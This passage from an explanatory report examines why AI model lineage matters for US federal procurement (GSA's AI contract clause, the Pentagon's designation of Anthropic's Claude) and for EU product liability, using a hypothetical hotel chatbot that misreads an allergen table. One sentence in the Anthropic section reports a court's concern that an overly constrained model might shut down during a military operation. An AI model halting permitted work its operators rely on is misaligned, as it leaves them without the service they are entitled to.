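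An AI rule could copy that arrangement. Whoever first sold a model or a product built on it would file the model's lineage once, and Norwick's customers would keep the reference number. The lineage would be harder to check than a plot of land, but the consequences can be just as severe. South Korea dropped Naver from its national contest over a borrowed encoder. Under the House committees' proposed bar on Chinese models in federal systems, a supplier that admitted to using one would lose the sale.

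### The US government's AI contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the US government, already includes rules on where AI comes from in its terms for buying it. GSA's first draft, which was very broad, came out in March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to disclose every AI system it used for a contract within 30 days of winning it. The contractor could have used only American systems, with no AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It would also have been responsible for any company that supplied the AI, even one that had no contract with the government.

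A ban on foreign components would have covered far more than Chinese models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that even American companies use foreign training data, overseas developers and open-source code written by people around the world. The draft also covered ordinary software with an AI feature, such as a document system with AI search. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have been vouching for an AI supplier many times its size.

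GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that the draft applied only where a large language model processed government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and those "incidental" to what the government was buying. The draft now required contractors to "maximize" their use of American models but let them keep minor foreign components that posed no security risk. It also assigned duties to four kinds of supplier, from the model's developer to the company delivering the finished product.

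Nobody defined "incidental", and Holland & Knight (2026) expected contractors to test the limits of the word. The Coalition, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), complained that most contractors neither own nor operate the model underneath their product and can't take responsibility for it. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. That is hard to dispute, because a company that downloads a free model has no contract with its developer to which it could add those duties. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and that the possible exclusion of open-source AI was one of the main objections.

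GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. Wiley Rein, a law firm, summarizes it in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data | The same, where the model is a material feature of the purchase |
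| AI embedded in ordinary tools | Covered | Exempt in common products or if incidental | Document and productivity tools covered if the model is a material feature |
| Suppliers covered | Anyone who directly or indirectly provides the AI | Four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Contractors must "maximize" American models | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for open components and fully open models |

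GSA thus withdrew part of its June concession on embedded tools. The clause now covers a word processor whose writing assistant handles an agency's documents, but it doesn't apply if the agency doesn't use the assistant. It also doesn't apply when contractors use AI only for their own internal work.

The rules for an open model depend on how much its developer has published. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down the supply chain for a "fully open" model, which comes with its code and training data as well as its weights. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, models released with only their weights get no such exception. These include Qwen, Kimi and most American open models. The distinction makes sense if the worry is hidden flaws, which are easier to find with more information. However, the clause's narrower definition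 of a subcontractor seems to resolve PSC's objection, because a laboratory that has only published weights never handles the government's data.

Suppose Norwick sells ReplyDesk to an agency that runs guest lodges. The chat assistant is the whole product, so the clause would apply. Norwick would have to consider the foreign-control terms because Osprey-32B is a Chinese open-weight model, even though the agency saw only the name ReplyDesk. If Norwick broke the terms, the agency could stop using the assistant at any time. If it ended the contract over the breach, Norwick could owe the cost of removing the product, up to 25 percent of the order. An agency can enforce these terms more easily than a city can police websites, because it already has a contract with the company responsible for complying.

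### Finding Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude, an American model, made thousands of companies ask which model was in their products. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept any lawful use, and it refused on 26 February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

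Before that, the Pentagon had already told two large defence contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 25 February. Such a company can check its own subscriptions in a day, but it can't as easily check whether the tools it buys use Claude. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out in March that the designation under one of the two laws Hegseth used covers products with "embedded or incidental" information technology, and that the ban applies to all subcontractors.

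By July the requests were arriving in many versions. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes simple checkboxes, one of them so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box, and long questionnaires. A typical questionnaire asked a contractor:

- whether it used Claude or any other Anthropic product itself
- whether anything it delivered was powered by Anthropic's technology or integrated with it
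- whether any subcontractor, or any vendor further down, used Anthropic in its part of the work
- whether it planned to adopt Anthropic's products later
- whether it could remove them completely, and how soon.

Many of these forms ended with a reminder that a false statement to the government is a crime. Some large contractors drafted their own forms, so a small supplier with several customers could receive several different ones in a week. Mayer Brown advised companies not to certify more than they had checked.

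A contractor also had to know where it used Claude, because the ban covered only Pentagon contracts. Its engineers could keep using Claude on software for an airline but not for the navy. Even a contractor that knew this could be unsure how to answer the questions. If a programmer wrote part of a navy system with Claude's help, the finished code would not contain Claude, but Claude would arguably have been used to perform the contract.

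A label saying "American model" would have been useless to all these companies because it doesn't name the laboratory. In January nobody had a reason to record which American laboratory had made the model inside a search tool, but in March a company could lose a contract over it. Records of a product's components are useful partly because nobody can predict which entry will matter. The companies could have answered most of the questionnaire from a bill of materials that listed the model's producer, as in the G7's elements, provided that each vendor had filled it in.

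The courts have split over the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

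Anthropic has since asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to an October report, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Until it does, contractors must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers.

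### Makers of defective components

Product liability law lets someone injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each country has to write it into national law, so claimants in countries that are late may have to wait.

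Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a remote server. A manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including parts made by others. The maker of a component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to include it. Software and many online services count as components, so a company selling access to a model through an API could be liable alongside the company that built a product on it. If both are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, and the two companies can argue afterwards about how to divide it.

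Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is solely liable for the software's defects. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby should be exempt. A court will probably have to decide whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services.

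The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to things that people use only for work, and companies can't claim under it. The main fear about Chinese coding models is that they write insecure code, and the directive would mostly not cover the resulting harm. A business that lost its customer database because of such code would have to sue under its contract.

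People who sue over software usually struggle to prove their case. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that her claim is likely to be right but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

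### A guest with an allergy

Suppose a hotel in Lisbon starts using a new version of ReplyDesk in January 2027, and Portugal has the new rules in force. The kitchen gives the assistant an accurate table of dishes and allergens. A guest with a severe celery allergy asks about the lentil soup. The assistant reads the wrong column and tells her it contains no celery. She eats the soup, spends two nights in hospital and loses a week's pay. Her losses total €6,000.

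She doesn't need to know about Osprey-32B to claim the money. She might sue the hotel under ordinary law for giving her wrong information. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. Nobody had to establish which model the chatbot used. Under the directive she can also claim from Norwick, which put ReplyDesk on the market and can't avoid liability by blaming a component.

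If Norwick has no office in the EU, she can claim from the company that imported the product. If she can't find out who that was, she can ask the firm that sold ReplyDesk to the hotel. That firm becomes liable itself unless it identifies a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. Few disclosure duties have such a direct consequence, but the seller only has to name a company, not a model.

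The model's name could still help her prove the defect. Her lawyer could look for published reports of Osprey-32B misreading tables, and an expert could test it without Norwick's cooperation. Suppose that the expert asks each model 1,000 questions about similar tables:

| Model | Answers taken from the wrong column |
|---|---|
| Norwick-Chat 2, the model in ReplyDesk | 41 |
| Osprey-32B, its base | 38 |
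| Another company's model, also derived from Osprey-32B | 36 |
| Two unrelated models of similar size | 2 and 4 |

The results would show that the mistake was not limited to one conversation and that comparable models avoid it. She could have obtained much of this evidence through a court order, so a label would mainly save time. The label would also identify a second possible defendant, which matters if Norwick goes bankrupt. But Osprey Lab is in China and gave its model away, so she would be unlikely to collect anything from it.

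Regulators gain more from the model's name. An official who knows only that ReplyDesk made the mistake can order Norwick to fix one product. If she also knows that ReplyDesk's model derives from Osprey-32B, she can check other products for the same fault. Suppose companies sell 300 chat assistants in Portugal, and 12 of them, including ReplyDesk, use models derived from Osprey. If each of the 12 answers 500 questions a day about allergens and gets 4 percent wrong, together they give 240 wrong answers a day. With complete records of which models the assistants use, she could contact all 12 companies that afternoon.

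Without records, she would have to test the products. The multiple-choice test of model ancestry would identify 10 or 11 of the 12 assistants and wrongly flag about three of the other 288 products. She could instead put the table questions to all 300 products, which would be slower but would also find assistants with the same fault but a different base model. During a ten-day search, the 12 assistants would give about 2,400 more wrong answers.

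The name also has to come with a test of the base model. If Osprey-32B had made only 3 mistakes in 1,000, the fault would lie in Norwick's fine-tuning, and a warning about Osprey would send 11 other companies looking for a problem they didn't have.

For those companies, a justified warning has legal effects as well as practical ones. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Once the fault in Osprey-32B is public, that defence is much weaker for everyone who built on the model. They can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within their control. A company that knows its product is built on Osprey-32B can test it, stop it from answering questions about allergens and retrain the model, but one whose supplier described the model only as "adapted for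 customer service" might read the same warning and not realize that it applied.
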